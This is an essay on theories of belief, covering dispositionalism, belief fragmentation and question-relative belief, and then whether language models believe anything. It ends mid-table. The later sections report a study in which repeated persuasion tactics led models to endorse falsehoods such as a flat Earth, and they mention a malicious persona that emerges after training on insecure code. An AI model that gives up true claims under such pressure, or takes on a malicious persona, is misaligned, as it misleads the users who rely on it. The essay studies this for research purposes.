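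Schwitzgebel argues that "belief" is among the most important words in philosophy, so it should name the most important thing it plausibly could. He thinks how people generally act and react matters more than what they endorse on reflection, which can be called "judgement" instead. He adds that intellectualism invites people to think too well of themselves. Daniel will conclude that he believes in equal respect if he only has to ask himself what he endorses. If belief includes conduct, he also has to consider whom he listens to and whom he steps aside for in the hallway.

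This argument gives conduct more weight, but sincere endorsement still counts for something. Schwitzgebel therefore describes Daniel as in between believing and not believing, rather than as simply lacking the belief.

One objection is that Daniel may become defensive if others tell him he doesn't fully believe what he says, so it might do more good to grant him the belief and point out the behaviour that doesn't fit it. Schwitzgebel replies that the evidence on which approach changes people is mixed. A second objection is that Gendler could draw just as much attention to conduct by stressing the importance of aliefs. Schwitzgebel doesn't object to this in principle, but guesses that philosophers will give conduct more attention if the word "belief" already covers it.

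Both replies rest on predictions about how people will respond to a choice of words, and Schwitzgebel calls the argument conjectural. The argument also depends on what one wants the word for. He distinguishes using belief reports to convey what someone would say from using them to predict or explain what they will do. One report usually serves both purposes, as when a colleague says that he believes his class starts at two. No simple report can serve both in Daniel's case. His uncle, preparing for their next political argument, needs to know what Daniel will say, while the custodians Daniel meets at work have more reason to care how he will treat them.

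## Do these accounts really do without fragments?

Yalcin's chapter "Fragmented but Rational", in the essay collection *The Fragmented Mind* (2021), treats belief as both fragmented and relative to questions. Bozdag explains in a doctoral dissertation that each map in Yalcin's atlas is consistent, but two maps need not agree. Schwitzgebel's critics, rather than Schwitzgebel himself, use fragments to explain the cases he calls in-between.

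### Fragments labelled by questions

Bozdag lists four marks by which philosophers usually characterise a fragmented belief state. Yalcin's definitions match three of them fully and one in part.

| Mark of a fragmented state | Belief relative to questions |
|---|---|
| A person's beliefs at one time divide into separate belief states | Yes, with one selection of cells for each question |
| Each state is consistent and includes everything that follows from it | Consistent, but includes only the visible consequences |
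| The states are logically independent of one another | Yes, since the answer to one question does not constrain the others |
| Different states guide action in different situations | Yes, depending on the question at issue |

A question-relative state is therefore a set of fragments, each labeled with a question. But the label limits what a fragment makes available, so Mira's fragment for "Is Ann coming?" does not put the proposition that somebody is coming in the foreground. In Lewis's theory, by contrast, a fragment includes every consequence of its contents.

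The label also limits how many fragments a person can have. Aronowitz (2023), reviewing the collection, observes that Elga and Rayo's fragments conflict by picking out different sets of worlds, while Yalcin's conflict by dividing up the worlds differently. So on Yalcin's view, a person can't hold opposite answers to one question in two fragments at the same time. A follower of Lewis can put Antonio's churchgoing faith in one fragment and his doubts in another, but Yalcin can't, because both answer the same question.

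Labelling information by question is also more restrictive than labelling it by occasion, as an access table does. Aronowitz imagines one person who finds more informative questions easier to answer and another who answers better while spinning in a circle. Elga and Rayo's table records both as people whose information depends on circumstances. But only the informative question gives the person something to reason from. On Yalcin's account, only a change of question can move someone from one fragment to another. This excludes cases like spinning, but it also leaves Yalcin unable to explain why Chip forgets his code when loud music is playing.

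Some apparent fragmentation disappears once we account for the information in a question. Egan describes someone who can answer the yes-or-no question of whether the youngest von Trapp child was called Gretl, but not an open question asking for the child's name. He says that both answers require exactly the same information. Aronowitz disagrees. Someone who remembers only that the name began with an A can answer the yes-or-no question (wrongly) but not the open one. The yes-or-no question also supplies a name. A person with a single, unified body of information could therefore do better on it than on the open question. Jack's case is harder to explain away, because neither of his questions supplies its own answer.

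### Fragmented but rational

Lewis and Stalnaker both saw fragmentation as falling short of ideal rationality, even if a fragmented person can still act sensibly. As the title of his chapter suggests, Yalcin thinks a mind can be fragmented without being irrational.

One reason to agree with him comes from David Makinson's preface paradox. An author has good grounds for each claim in her book, and also for thinking that the book contains a mistake somewhere. Suppose the book makes 300 independent claims and she is 99% confident of each. The probability that all of them are true is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. It seems sensible for her to believe each claim and also to believe that at least one is false, although these 301 beliefs can't all be true. Relative to questions, she answers "yes" to "Is this claim true?" for each of the 300 and "no" to "Are all of them true?". A rule requiring her answers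 to be jointly consistent would forbid this combination.

Yalcin's definitions don't include that rule, because they place no constraints on how answers to different questions fit together.

Möller Kalpak (2020), in *Delusions and other question-sensitive beliefs*, argues that Yalcin's model is too permissive. Some philosophers deny that delusions are beliefs, because deluded people often fail to connect them with the rest of what they think. Others reply that ordinary beliefs are compartmentalized too. Yalcin's model fits this reply, since a delusion can be a person's answer to one question without affecting their answers to others. But people who classify delusions as beliefs usually want to call them irrational, and Möller Kalpak warns that, without further constraints, the model risks counting them as rational.

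The Capgras delusion, in which someone is convinced that an impostor has replaced a person close to them, shows how hard it is to find the right constraint. Suppose a man answers "no" to "Is the woman in front of me my wife?", "yes" to "Is my wife in the house?" and "no" to "Is any other woman in the house?". Any two of these answers can be true together, but all three can't. Lewis's three beliefs about Princeton had the same structure. Even the rules that Hoek adds to connect overlapping questions allow the man's answers, because no two of his questions have a part in common.

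The deluded man differs from Lewis in how he responds when the three questions come up together. Lewis gave up two of his beliefs, whereas the deluded man may keep all of his and invent a reason. A theory of rational fragmentation therefore seems to need a rule about revising answers as well as rules about which answers may coexist. Requiring full consistency would be simpler, but it would count Lewis and the author with her preface as irrational along with the deluded man.

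Aronowitz uses an example from Augustine's *Confessions*. Augustine comes to think that God is immaterial but can't stop picturing God as spread out through space. He notices the conflict and fights the images, but they keep coming back. Aronowitz thinks this kind of division may be a problem for Yalcin's view that people reason from one fragment at a time. Noticing a conflict seems to require having both sides of it in mind.

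### Two stored beliefs or one mixed pattern?

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2017), in *Against dispositionalism*, use fragments to defend representationalism against Schwitzgebel's in-between cases. Schwitzgebel argues that representationalists will struggle to describe someone who only half matches the pattern of a believer, because a representation is either in the mind or not. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum answer that one mind can store many representations in separate fragments. On their account, the white professor has an egalitarian belief in one fragment, which she uses for speech and conscious planning, and a racist belief in another, which produces quick reactions such as crossing the street to avoid someone. Geraldine likewise believes both that her son smokes marijuana and that he doesn't.

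They explain the half-forgotten surname by differences in access rather than by fragments. A single stored representation can be available to more or fewer mental systems, be easier or harder to access, and need more or fewer prompts. On their view, the example seems to lack a clear answer only because Schwitzgebel's description leaves out these details.

They then argue that dispositions can't play the role of beliefs, partly because a disposition alone doesn't cause behavior. Fragility alone does not break a glass; something has to hit it. Similarly, they say, a disposition to fetch beer does not make anyone get up without some mental event, such as the activation of a representation. Schwitzgebel could reply that the real cause is whatever underlies the disposition, as the structure of the glass underlies its fragility. But if the underlying state is a pattern in the brain, they see no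 prospect of general laws connecting brain areas with particular beliefs. If it is a mental representation, he has accepted representationalism. He also can't easily deny that beliefs are causes, since he counts drawing conclusions among a believer's dispositions, and drawing a conclusion is a causal process.

They support this with an experiment on inference. People read a sentence such as "If there is a 3 then there is an 8" and then saw a digit too briefly to notice it. An unnoticed 3 made them quicker to respond to 8, but an unnoticed 8 did not speed up their responses to 3. This asymmetry suggests that the mind was applying a rule to a structured sentence, because a mere association between the numbers would probably work both ways.

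Schwitzgebel's best reply compares belief with personality. Something inside extraverts causes their behaviour, but nobody concludes that being an extravert means having an internal switch set to "E". Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum accept that traits help to predict what people do, but they think that beliefs must be among the causes of behaviour and that traits are not. The argument therefore depends on whether a belief is more like extraversion or more like whatever makes an extravert accept a particular invitation. People ordinarily use "belief" for both.

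Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum also argue from card sorting. They cite work from 1956 in which people asked to make a pile of spades and clubs were much faster, and made fewer mistakes, than people asked to make a pile of cards that were neither diamonds nor hearts. The two piles contain the same cards. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum attribute the difference to the form of the representation. Someone with the negative instruction who sees a spade has to translate "spade" into "not a diamond and not a heart" before acting.

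A dispositionalist can distinguish the two beliefs, because the two groups would describe their task differently if asked. But the dispositionalist has no explanation of why one group is slower. The experiment is a worse problem for Yalcin. "Is this card a spade or a club?" and "Is this card neither a diamond nor a heart?" divide the possible worlds in the same way, so for him they are one question, with one answer for each card.

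Their last main argument uses cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding attitudes that conflict. In a 1959 experiment by Leon Festinger and James Carlsmith, people did a pointless task that involved turning knobs. The experimenters then paid them either $1 or $20 to tell the next participants that it was fun. Those paid $1 later rated the task as more enjoyable than those paid $20 did. The usual explanation is that $20 was a good reason to tell a small lie, but those paid $1 had lied for almost nothing. On this view, that conflicted with their idea of themselves as decent people, so they came to believe that the task had been fun.

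Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum use this to explain why Geraldine, in Schwitzgebel's story, openly criticises a friend whose child smokes marijuana. They say that the topic activates both of her conflicting beliefs and makes her uncomfortable, and that she relieves the discomfort by judging her friend harshly.

The knob experiment is good evidence that conflict between attitudes can change them, and Schwitzgebel's account gives no reason to expect this. It is weaker evidence that the attitudes are stored sentences, because a dispositionalist can also accept that people's patterns of thought and feeling tend to change under such conflict. The point about Geraldine is weaker still, because any mother who strongly disapproves of marijuana might criticise her friend, whether or not she had suspicions about her own son.

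### The trouble with storing everything

Schwitzgebel answers in *Dispositionalism, Yay! Representationalism, Boo!*, a chapter due in print in 2026. An excerpt, *Representational Realism and the Problem of Tacit Belief* (2025), describes an "industrial-strength" representationalism, in the spirit of Mandelbaum and the philosopher Jerry Fodor, with four commitments. Presence means that believing there is beer in the fridge normally requires a representation with that content somewhere in the mind. Discreteness means the representation is either there or not, apart from brief or rare exceptions. Kinematics means beliefs and desires cause actions and inferences because of their particular contents. Specificity means each action comes from retrieving certain representations rather than other, closely related ones.

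Schwitzgebel then counts the beliefs that a person would have to store on this view. Cynthia believes that there are a few beers in her fridge. She would readily agree that there are fewer than 100, fewer than 101, and so on without end. Even leaving out the numbers, her beliefs can differ about brand, price, container, place and other features. Nine such features with ten values each yield a billion combinations. If she stored only 1% of them, she would still have ten million representations of the beer in one fridge.

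Representationalists usually reply by distinguishing core beliefs, which a person stores, from tacit beliefs, which the person can quickly derive from them. Cynthia might store only that there are four bottles of Lucky Lager in the fridge door. Schwitzgebel objects that Presence then fails for nearly everything she believes. Counting whatever a person can quickly derive as a belief also includes too much. A number is divisible by 3 only if the sum of its digits is, so anyone who knows this can quickly work out that 112 is not divisible by 3, since 1 + 1 + 2 = 4. Yet most people had no belief about this before they did the sum. Schwitzgebel adds that someone with contradictory representations might tacitly believe everything, since everything follows from a contradiction. This last point is less convincing against Mandelbaum, who puts the contradictory representations in separate fragments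 so that people don't reason from both at once.

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum think that response times could reveal which beliefs a person stores. Someone who stores the belief that there are eight planets should confirm it faster than the claim that there are fewer than 127, because inferring the second claim takes time. But they concede in a note that retrieving an old password may take longer than judging whether there are more atoms in the universe than Presidents Bush, which few people have considered before. Schwitzgebel points out that response times also include the time it takes to understand the words. A difference in speed would at best suggest which beliefs are stored, and the division into core and tacit beliefs remains a guess about how the mind works.

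Schwitzgebel also raises the problem of identifying which representations cause a given action. When Cynthia goes to the kitchen, she may have retrieved "there is beer in the fridge", "there is Lucky Lager in the fridge door" or both, and nothing in her behaviour favours any of these possibilities over the others.

None of this shows that fragments don't exist, and Schwitzgebel does not claim that it does. He allows that a stored representation might accompany every belief, and even that a person might have contradictory representations if there were good enough evidence for them, but he refuses to define belief by them. If researchers found two separate stores in the professor's mind, she would still have the same dispositions and he would still call her in between. His account does without fragments only in the sense that it makes no claim about what underlies a person's dispositions.

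The remaining disagreement is about how to describe her. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum say that she believes in racial equality and also believes its opposite. Schwitzgebel thinks that nobody can fully match both patterns, just as nobody can be thoroughly extraverted and thoroughly introverted at once. He adds that "she believes both" is uninformative until somebody explains when she acts in which way, and that this explanation then supplies all the information. Bendaña and Mandelbaum (2021), in *The Fragmentation of Belief*, come close to resolving the disagreement. They say that readers who want to reserve "belief" for states that people endorse on reflection can replace it with "information" throughout. Schwitzgebel could accept most of their chapter after that substitution.

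### Does any of it explain behaviour?

Norby (2014) argues in *Against fragmentation* that fragments merely redescribe what they are supposed to explain. His example is Magellan, whose three beliefs about the streets of his town conflict in the same way as Lewis's, and who never brings all three to mind at once. To predict which directions Magellan will give, a theorist needs a law such as "if you believe something, you will act as if it is true whenever the fragment containing it is active". But if "active" just means that the fragment is guiding your behaviour, the law amounts only to the claim that you will act as if something is true when you are disposed to act as if it is true.

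The theorist could make the law informative by adding the conditions under which particular memories come to mind. Psychologists have found many of these, such as how recently a person used the memory and whether something in the surroundings prompts it. People who can't name the capital of Oregon may recall it when they see the letters "Sal". According to Norby, however, the theorist can then make predictions from those findings without fragments.

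Norby also doubts that fragments correspond to real divisions in memory. Psychologists distinguish, for example, memory for living things from memory for tools. A picture of an octopus can bring to mind what someone knows about octopuses but not what they know about spiders, although both belong to memory for living things. If the person's beliefs about octopuses and spiders conflicted, a fragmentation theorist would have to split that one system between two fragments.

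A weaker law, that people act on each of their beliefs in some circumstances, doesn't help either, because it doesn't distinguish belief from mere acceptance. If someone says "The man with the gold tooth stole my hat", a listener who knows that the tooth isn't gold may not correct this and may talk as though it were. The listener acts in some circumstances as if the tooth is gold, but doesn't believe that it is.

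Representationalists direct part of this charge at other fragmentation theorists. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum say that Elga and Rayo's version restates the data without explaining them, because it leaves out what keeps the fragments apart. But positing real divisions in memory invites Norby's point about the octopus and the spider. *Belief Fragments and Mental Files* describes the resulting dilemma, in which fragments threaten to be either "explanatorily lightweight or empirically refuted". Bendaña and Mandelbaum avoid empirical refutation by defining a store partly by how the mind gets access to it. They see no important difference between two stores that a person can use only one at a time and a single store that a person can use only half of at a time. This protects their view from evidence about the layout of memory, but if every prompt that retrieves a different memory marks a new fragment,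 there will be almost as many fragments as memories.

Norby's argument applies to Yalcin if we replace "fragment" with "question". Someone who believes something relative to a question will act on it when that question is at issue. This is informative only if we can tell which question is at issue without first looking at what the person does. Often we can, since we can usually tell a spoken question's alternatives, and Hoek uses the payoffs of a choice to identify the question it raises. The gold tooth is also less of a problem, because the listener would answer "no" if asked directly whether the tooth was gold. But when a theorist picks the question after seeing the behaviour, Norby's argument is as damaging to Yalcin as to Lewis.

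Schwitzgebel would accept much of the charge. He says of such cases, "Display the dispositional structure and you're done". Norby himself sets in-between belief aside as a notion for different cases. The example of mere acceptance doesn't harm Schwitzgebel's view, since the listener lacks nearly every disposition of someone who believes that the tooth is gold, including any feeling of assent. A description can still be useful without naming a mechanism. If people who say that there is beer in the fridge usually also go there for a drink and feel surprised to find none, then when we hear someone say it and describe her as believing it, we can predict what else she will do and feel. This depends on the dispositions tending to go together. In an in-between case they don't, so we have to base our predictions on the details of her dispositions.

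### Why unlimited versions fit anything

The example of Ben and the closed bridge shows how easily each account can fit whatever happens. The table adds a lunch at which a colleague asks him about the bridge. It then describes his behaviour in terms of fragments, questions and dispositions, with no limits on any of them.

| Occasion | Ben treats the bridge as | Fragment | Question | Disposition |
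|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the email | Closed | Worlds where it is closed | Is the bridge closed, and is it raining in Oslo? | To treat it as closed when reading the email |
| Driving, first morning | Open | Worlds where it is open | Is the bridge closed, and is it raining in Lima? | To treat it as open on the first morning |
| Talking at lunch | Closed | Worlds where it is closed | Is the bridge closed, and is it raining in Cairo? | To treat it as closed at lunch |
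| Driving, second morning | Open | Worlds where it is open | Is the bridge closed, and is it raining in Perth? | To treat it as open on the second morning |

Each fragment is consistent and active on one occasion. The questions are absurd, but they divide the worlds in four different ways, each with four cells. Yalcin's definitions allow Ben's state to return the two "closed" cells for the question that mentions Oslo and the two "open" cells for the question that mentions Lima. The list of dispositions fits because it just repeats the second column. The same method works for any finite set of occasions, as long as what the person does on each one makes sense by itself, because there are always enough irrelevant facts to tell the questions apart.

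Ben had two possible responses on each of four occasions, so he could have shown any of 2⁴, or 16, patterns. Each of the three descriptions could have been made to fit any of the 16, so its fit with the one he showed is no evidence for it. A single set of worlds that settles whether the bridge is closed fits only two patterns, in which he treats it as closed every time or open every time. If a theorist says beforehand that Ben has one fragment for driving and another for everything else, four patterns fit. His actual behaviour is one of the four, which is some evidence for the theory. Over ten occasions, the same two fragments would still fit only four of 1,024 patterns. Norby's charge is therefore right about fragments that a theorist can add at will, but much less damaging to a theory with two fragments and a fixed rule for when each is active.

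Each account's predictions therefore depend on the limits it places on its own material. Hoek's limit is strict. "Is the bridge closed?" is part of all four questions in the table, so Ben's answers would have to agree. A rational person could then show only two patterns of behaviour, and Ben's is neither. Hoek would have to say that Ben is irrational, or that he was driving out of habit on those mornings.

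Bendaña and Mandelbaum constrain fragments with rules about how they form and change. A contradiction within one fragment triggers a revision, but a contradiction between fragments may not. People normally update one fragment at a time, and they may have copies of the same belief in several. New surroundings tend to open new fragments. These rules are meant to explain why a dog that has learned in one room to expect food after a bell, and has unlearned this in another, salivates at the bell again when it returns to the first room. On this account, Ben might have stored the news about the bridge in a fragment connected with reading email without updating the one he uses in the car.

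In *Reasoning III (Fragmentation)*, a 2004 blog post, Schwarz would posit a fragmented belief only if the best explanation of some of a person's actions is that they take something to be true, the best explanation of others is that they don't, and a change of mind can't account for the difference. If someone claims to be a vegetarian while eating a steak, a hearer will first suspect that they have an unusual idea of what vegetarians eat. This standard guards against positing fragments just to solve the problem of deduction. Schwarz notes that if every calculation joined two fragments, almost every mathematical belief would need its own fragment. By his standard, Ben might just be forgetting, losing the belief by morning and regaining it by lunch.

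Schwitzgebel's limit comes from the stereotype, the profile of a believer that, he says in *Dispositionalism vs. Representationalism* (2022), ordinary psychology supplies or scientists may construct. A theorist therefore can't invent a belief whose stereotype is to avoid the bridge at lunch and drive towards it in the mornings. But this limit only determines which dispositions count. It doesn't require a person to have all or none of them. If the four occasions in the table were the whole stereotype, "in between" would cover all 14 mixed patterns out of the 16 possible. Saying that Ben is in between therefore predicts very little about him. To predict whether he will turn off before the bridge tomorrow, we need to know which of the 14 patterns is his.

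## When does a language model count as believing something?

Schwitzgebel's stereotypes include conscious experiences, such as surprise at finding no beer in the fridge. Nobody has a reliable way to tell whether a language model has experiences, so it is unclear whether a model could match such a stereotype even if it always answered and reasoned like a believer. In *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"*, Schwitzgebel responds by separating what people can check in a model from what they can't.

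Schwitzgebel calls his refusal to define belief by a believer's inner workings superficialism. Suppose your friends Trina and Jordan would both call plaid dungarees hideous, recoil at the sight of them and think less of anyone who wore them, but Jordan's inner workings are unlike other people's. A philosopher could say that Trina believes plaid dungarees are hideous while Jordan only "schmelieves" it. People would then want a third word for what the two friends share, and Schwitzgebel thinks they would actually use that word, because they care about what their friends will do, feel and conclude.

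The argument works well when two believers have the same dispositions in every circumstance. A language model is more likely to resemble a human believer in familiar circumstances and differ in unusual ones. Knowing how the model works may help predict where it will differ, but a superficialist can accept this without making the inner workings part of the definition of belief.

### Belief without the conscious part

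Schwitzgebel expects people to disagree for a long time about whether AI systems are conscious, but to need in the meantime to say things like "the robot thinks the pills are in the second drawer". He therefore uses belief*, a notion of belief that leaves out experiences, and gives five conditions for a language model to believe* something. The examples in the table apply these conditions to the claim that Paris is the capital of France.

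| Condition | Example |
|---|---|
| It consistently states the claim when asked | It answers "Paris" when a user asks for the capital |
| It often states the claim when it is relevant to something else | It mentions the claim when explaining why the French government sits in Paris |
| It rarely denies the claim, or an obvious consequence of it, or professes ignorance | It does not answer "Lyon" or "I don't know" |
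| It commonly draws the obvious consequences that matter to its output | On reading that a firm has an office in the French capital, it treats the office as being in Paris |
| These dispositions are fairly stable unless it receives new evidence | It does not change its answer just because a user keeps objecting |

Words such as "consistently", "rarely" and "fairly" make the conditions vague. Schwitzgebel sees this vagueness as an advantage. For language models, as for people, he asks only whether ascribing a belief is good enough for the purpose at hand. *Three frameworks for AI mentality* (2026) similarly suggests replacing a yes-or-no notion of belief with one that varies by degree along several dimensions.

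A system that met all five conditions would clearly be a believer*. But if it had no experiences, Schwitzgebel would call it at best an in-between believer, because it would lack a large part of the stereotype. The white professor who argues for racial equality but grades with a bias is in between on one topic, whereas a lack of consciousness would affect everything a model believes*. A lack of consciousness therefore can't explain why a model's answers shift with framing on some topics and hold steady on others. To explain that, we have to check whether the model's behaviour fits the five conditions for a particular claim. A model that meets only some of them is in between believing* and not believing* the claim.

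Some philosophers think a system can have beliefs without having experiences. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, agree that on Schwitzgebel's view a system without experiences could be a borderline believer, but note that few theories of belief require any experience. If an alien species contacted us, they say, we could know that its members had beliefs without knowing whether they were conscious. The example supports a notion of belief that doesn't require consciousness. It doesn't show that the ordinary notion is like this, since people might attribute beliefs to the aliens partly because they assume the aliens have experiences.

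### Waffles, eggs and the periodic table

In early 2025, Schwitzgebel judged that language models did not generally meet his conditions for belief. When he asked ChatGPT 4.5 whether waffles are better than eggs, it sometimes chose waffles, sometimes chose eggs, and sometimes declined to choose until he pressed it. On 11 March 2025, he asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table. It first answered iron, with atomic number 27, then listed iron as 26 and cobalt as 27, and concluded that the answer was cobalt. On other attempts, it gave a right or wrong answer without contradicting itself.

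Both models are now several generations old. The question about manganese has a correct answer, so models' answers to it should become more uniform as models become more accurate. Neither answer about breakfast is correct, so accuracy alone won't make a model's answers agree. *Assessing the Belief Consistency of Large Language Models* (2026) tests models on multiple-choice questions designed so that any option is correct. It reports that size alone did not make models more consistent, but further training on code and mathematical text helped. A person with no settled taste in breakfasts might also answer differently on different days. Varying answers about waffles show that a model has no belief* about waffles, but they are little evidence of what it believes* on other subjects.

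Common knowledge is a better test. Schwitzgebel thinks models are very stable about facts such as the capital of France, though he refers readers to work by Anna Sokol, Marianna Ganapini and Nitesh Chawla that gives some reason for doubt. In *Do LLMs have core beliefs?* (2026), they tried to persuade models to abandon five such facts: that 2 + 2 = 4, that the Earth is round, that evolution is true, that people landed on the Moon, and that Madrid is the capital of Spain. They tested eight models available in October 2025 and eight successors available in February 2026. Each conversation began with a false claim, which the model rejected. They then used 20 tactics in succession, such as saying that friends should trust each other, or arguing that a system trained on text can't really know anything. They counted a model as having abandoned the fact if it endorsed the false claim or suspended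 judgement about the true one.

They found a way to make every model give way. The 2025 models usually did so within three to eight turns. Some of the newer ones resisted appeals to friendship and pointed out the manipulation, but gave way to arguments about whether their training could provide knowledge. (In notes to an earlier version of the study, Sokol and colleagues reported that Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 resisted in all five domains.)

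None of these tactics provides evidence that the Earth is flat, so giving way counts against the fifth condition. How much it counts depends partly on the scoring. Each model answered 20 times in each of five runs, which makes 100 answers per claim, and the researchers marked a turn as a failure if the model gave way there in any of the five runs. Suppose a model gave way in only 3% of its answers. If the answers were independent, the chance of at least one failure would be:

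1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95

Answers within a conversation are not independent, so this is only a rough guide. But the fifth condition requires only that a model be fairly stable, and a fairly stable model can still fail somewhere in the test.

A model might also play along without saying so. The researchers discouraged this in their prompts and excluded openly hypothetical answers, but they accept that they can't rule it out. They also didn't test people. A student in a philosophy seminar might concede that she can't be certain the Earth is round and still book a flight that only makes sense on a globe. On Schwitzgebel's account, what she goes on to do matters as much as the concession. In one published conversation, GPT-4o accepted that the Earth is flat and then explained that ships recede into the distance without dipping below the horizon. It was drawing consequences from the false claim, which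 both a believer and a storyteller would do.

### Other standards for machine belief

In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, David Chalmers proposes a term with a similar purpose, arguing that the systems people talk to have "quasi-beliefs". On his definition, as quoted in Congdon's *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (2025), a system quasi-believes something if one can interpret its behaviour as that of a believer. This definition is much easier to satisfy than the conditions for belief*. Chalmers says that a Roomba (a robot vacuum cleaner) with a map has quasi-beliefs about the shape of an apartment.

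Congdon objects that a single prompt telling a model to act as a villain can invert its quasi-beliefs. He concludes that quasi-beliefs are really predictions of what would be said in a particular context. But actors don't change their beliefs when they play villains, so the objection depends on whether the model's answers in the role are pretence. An interpreter could settle this by checking whether the model reverts to its earlier answers once the role ends, and whether the role affects what it does as well as what it says.

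Chalmers takes his definition from interpretationism, the view that to have beliefs and desires is to behave in ways that they predict well. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) describes how Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman apply this view to language models. Goldstein and Lederman attribute to each instance the desires to be helpful, honest and harmless, plus any goals its prompt specifies. Framing effects can then be explained by changes in desire, an explanation the other accounts leave out. If a prompt tells a model to reassure a nervous customer and the model then plays down a risk, its desires may have changed while its beliefs stayed the same.

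Representationalists require inner representations as well as predictable behaviour. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein ask whether models have inner representations of the world and stable dispositions to act. On the first question, they survey five conditions that philosophers have proposed: that inner states carry information about the world, that they cause behaviour, that they take part in recognisable reasoning, that their structure mirrors what they represent, and that a process of selection produced them. One example is a model trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello, with no description of the board or the rules. Researchers trained a separate program, called a probe, to read the position from the model's internal activity, and the probe identified the state of each square with an error rate of 1.7%.

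Goldstein and Levinstein conclude that models do represent the world, but that the evidence about action is inconclusive. A model that represents an Othello board must also be disposed to act on that representation to count as believing something about the board. Schwitzgebel instead considers dispositions more important than representations, since no inner representation could make up for missing dispositions.

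*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2025) proposes four standards for deciding whether a representation inside a model is enough like a belief to be called one. Accuracy requires the representation to be accurate about things the model can be expected to know. Coherence requires it to treat logically related claims consistently, uniformity requires it to work the same way across subjects, and use requires the model to rely on it in producing answers. Coherence and use correspond roughly to Schwitzgebel's conditions about consequences and relevance, but Herrmann and Levinstein apply them to a state inside the model. Schwitzgebel has no accuracy condition, because people can have any number of false beliefs. Testing for accuracy helps confirm that a researcher has found the model's own view of what is true rather than, say, its view of what most people would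 say.

Researchers can also test for use in a model's behaviour, by checking whether its decisions fit its stated probabilities. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) do this in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, as do Smolin and Wilder. If the decisions don't fit, asking only for the probabilities will give a misleading picture of what the model believes.

### Which entity believes?

Applying any of these standards requires deciding what the believer is. Schwitzgebel compares answers that a model gave in separate conversations, as if the model were a single believer. Chalmers argues that the believer is tied to a conversation. Beckmann and Butlin report that he rejects the model itself because it is an abstract mathematical function, doesn't change as a conversation develops, and behaves too differently in different contexts. The hardware is no better a candidate, since one machine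 may process many conversations at once and one conversation may pass through several machines. That leaves the instance, but because a company can switch models in the middle of a conversation, Chalmers prefers what he calls a thread, a series of instances in which each takes over the conversation from the one before.

Beckmann and Butlin prefer the instance to the thread, because a model keeps a record of its internal activity on earlier tokens and uses it to produce later ones. When researchers asked Claude for a line to rhyme with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", a representation of "rabbit" was active before the model had written any of the new line. If another model took over halfway through the line, it would receive only the text and have to build its own record, so it might plan a different ending.

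They also introduce two views based on personas. They define a persona as a stable set of dispositions that one can interpret as a character with fairly coherent beliefs and values. The main example is the helpful assistant. Another is "Aura", Chalmers's name for the character that appears when a long conversation about a model's own experience leads it to describe itself as conscious. In a small experiment, they took such a conversation with Qwen 3 32B, an open model, and edited only the stored record of the model's own earlier turns to push it back towards the assistant, leaving the text unchanged. They then asked "Who are you?" ten times. The unedited model always called itself a "ghost in the machine", and the edited one always called itself a language model.

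On the instance-persona view, the believer is an instance for as long as it keeps one persona. On the model-persona view, the believer is the persona, wherever the model adopts it. Suppose two users ask the same model whether any language model is conscious. The assistant says no in both conversations, but later in the second, the model adopts the Aura persona and says yes.

| What the believer is | Number of believers | What happened |
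|---|---|---|
| The model | 1 | It gave conflicting answers |
| The instance | 2 | One said no throughout, and the other changed its mind |
| The instance while it keeps one persona | 3 | Two said no, and the third said yes |
| The persona, in any conversation | 2 | The assistant said no, and Aura said yes |

Only the first description calls for fragments or in-between belief. The second is an ordinary change of mind, at least if the later answer is stable. In the last two, different believers disagree, which, like a disagreement between two people, doesn't show that either has divided beliefs. The same choice of description affects how to interpret the results of Sokol and colleagues. A model that accepts a flat Earth after 20 turns of pressure may have abandoned a belief*, or a new persona may have replaced the one that had it. Since they studied only what the models wrote, their results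 don't show which happened.

A theorist could abuse this by positing a new believer whenever two answers conflict, just as one can posit a new fragment for every occasion. The persona views therefore need independent evidence of where one persona ends and another begins. Beckmann and Butlin look for it in the internal activity of models, which might fall into a few distinct regions. They find partial evidence for three: the assistant, Aura and a malicious persona that can emerge when developers train a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code. They also distinguish personas from roles. Models that play Charles Darwin convincingly seem to keep most of their representations of what is true, so assigning a role in a prompt does not necessarily create a new believer.

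Rewording a question is even less likely to move a model out of the assistant persona. Nothing in the prompts would have done so when a model gave conflicting answers about the small claims story, so on the model-persona view, one believer gave both answers. Beckmann and Butlin accept that a persona can then believe something in one conversation and its opposite in another, if two users credibly tell it different things. They compare this to a person who believes different things at different times. An access table with a row for each conversation would describe the persona's beliefs at least as well. But Lewis could bring his beliefs about Princeton together and notice that they conflicted, while a persona can't do this across conversations unless someone supplies text from one in the other.

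Even if the believer is an instance, one believer can be inconsistent when two prompts differ only at the end. The two answers about the courts seem to come from two believers on this view, but an instance that has received the story and not yet the question would already be disposed to answer "Yes" to either wording. Its dispositions conflict before anyone asks, because dispositions include what a believer would do in circumstances that never arise. If the prompts differ from the first line, for example because the developer's instructions assign different roles, the only instance they share is the model with an empty context. Treating that instance as the believer is almost the same as treating the model as the believer.

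## How much do language models' answers shift with framing?

A language model can answer the same question differently each time, because its tokens are usually sampled at random. So when two wordings of a question get different answers, the wording may not be the cause. Smolin and Wilder therefore treat each answer as a noisy measurement of a single credence, then check how well that credence predicts the model's answers to other prompts.

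### Sixteen prompts about one event

They tested nine models on 500 cases in each of three domains. In the medical domain, the model reads a patient's profile from a US health survey and judges whether the patient has chronic kidney disease. In the social domain, it reads part of a game of Werewolf, in which players with secret roles try to work out who the werewolves are, and judges whether a particular player is a werewolf. In the scientific domain, it reads the materials for a survey experiment and judges whether one group of participants gave higher answers on average than another.

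For each case, Smolin and Wilder wrote 16 prompts about the same event, all of which let the model reason before answering. The table gives the versions for kidney disease.

| Kind of prompt | Number | What the model has to do |
|---|---|---|
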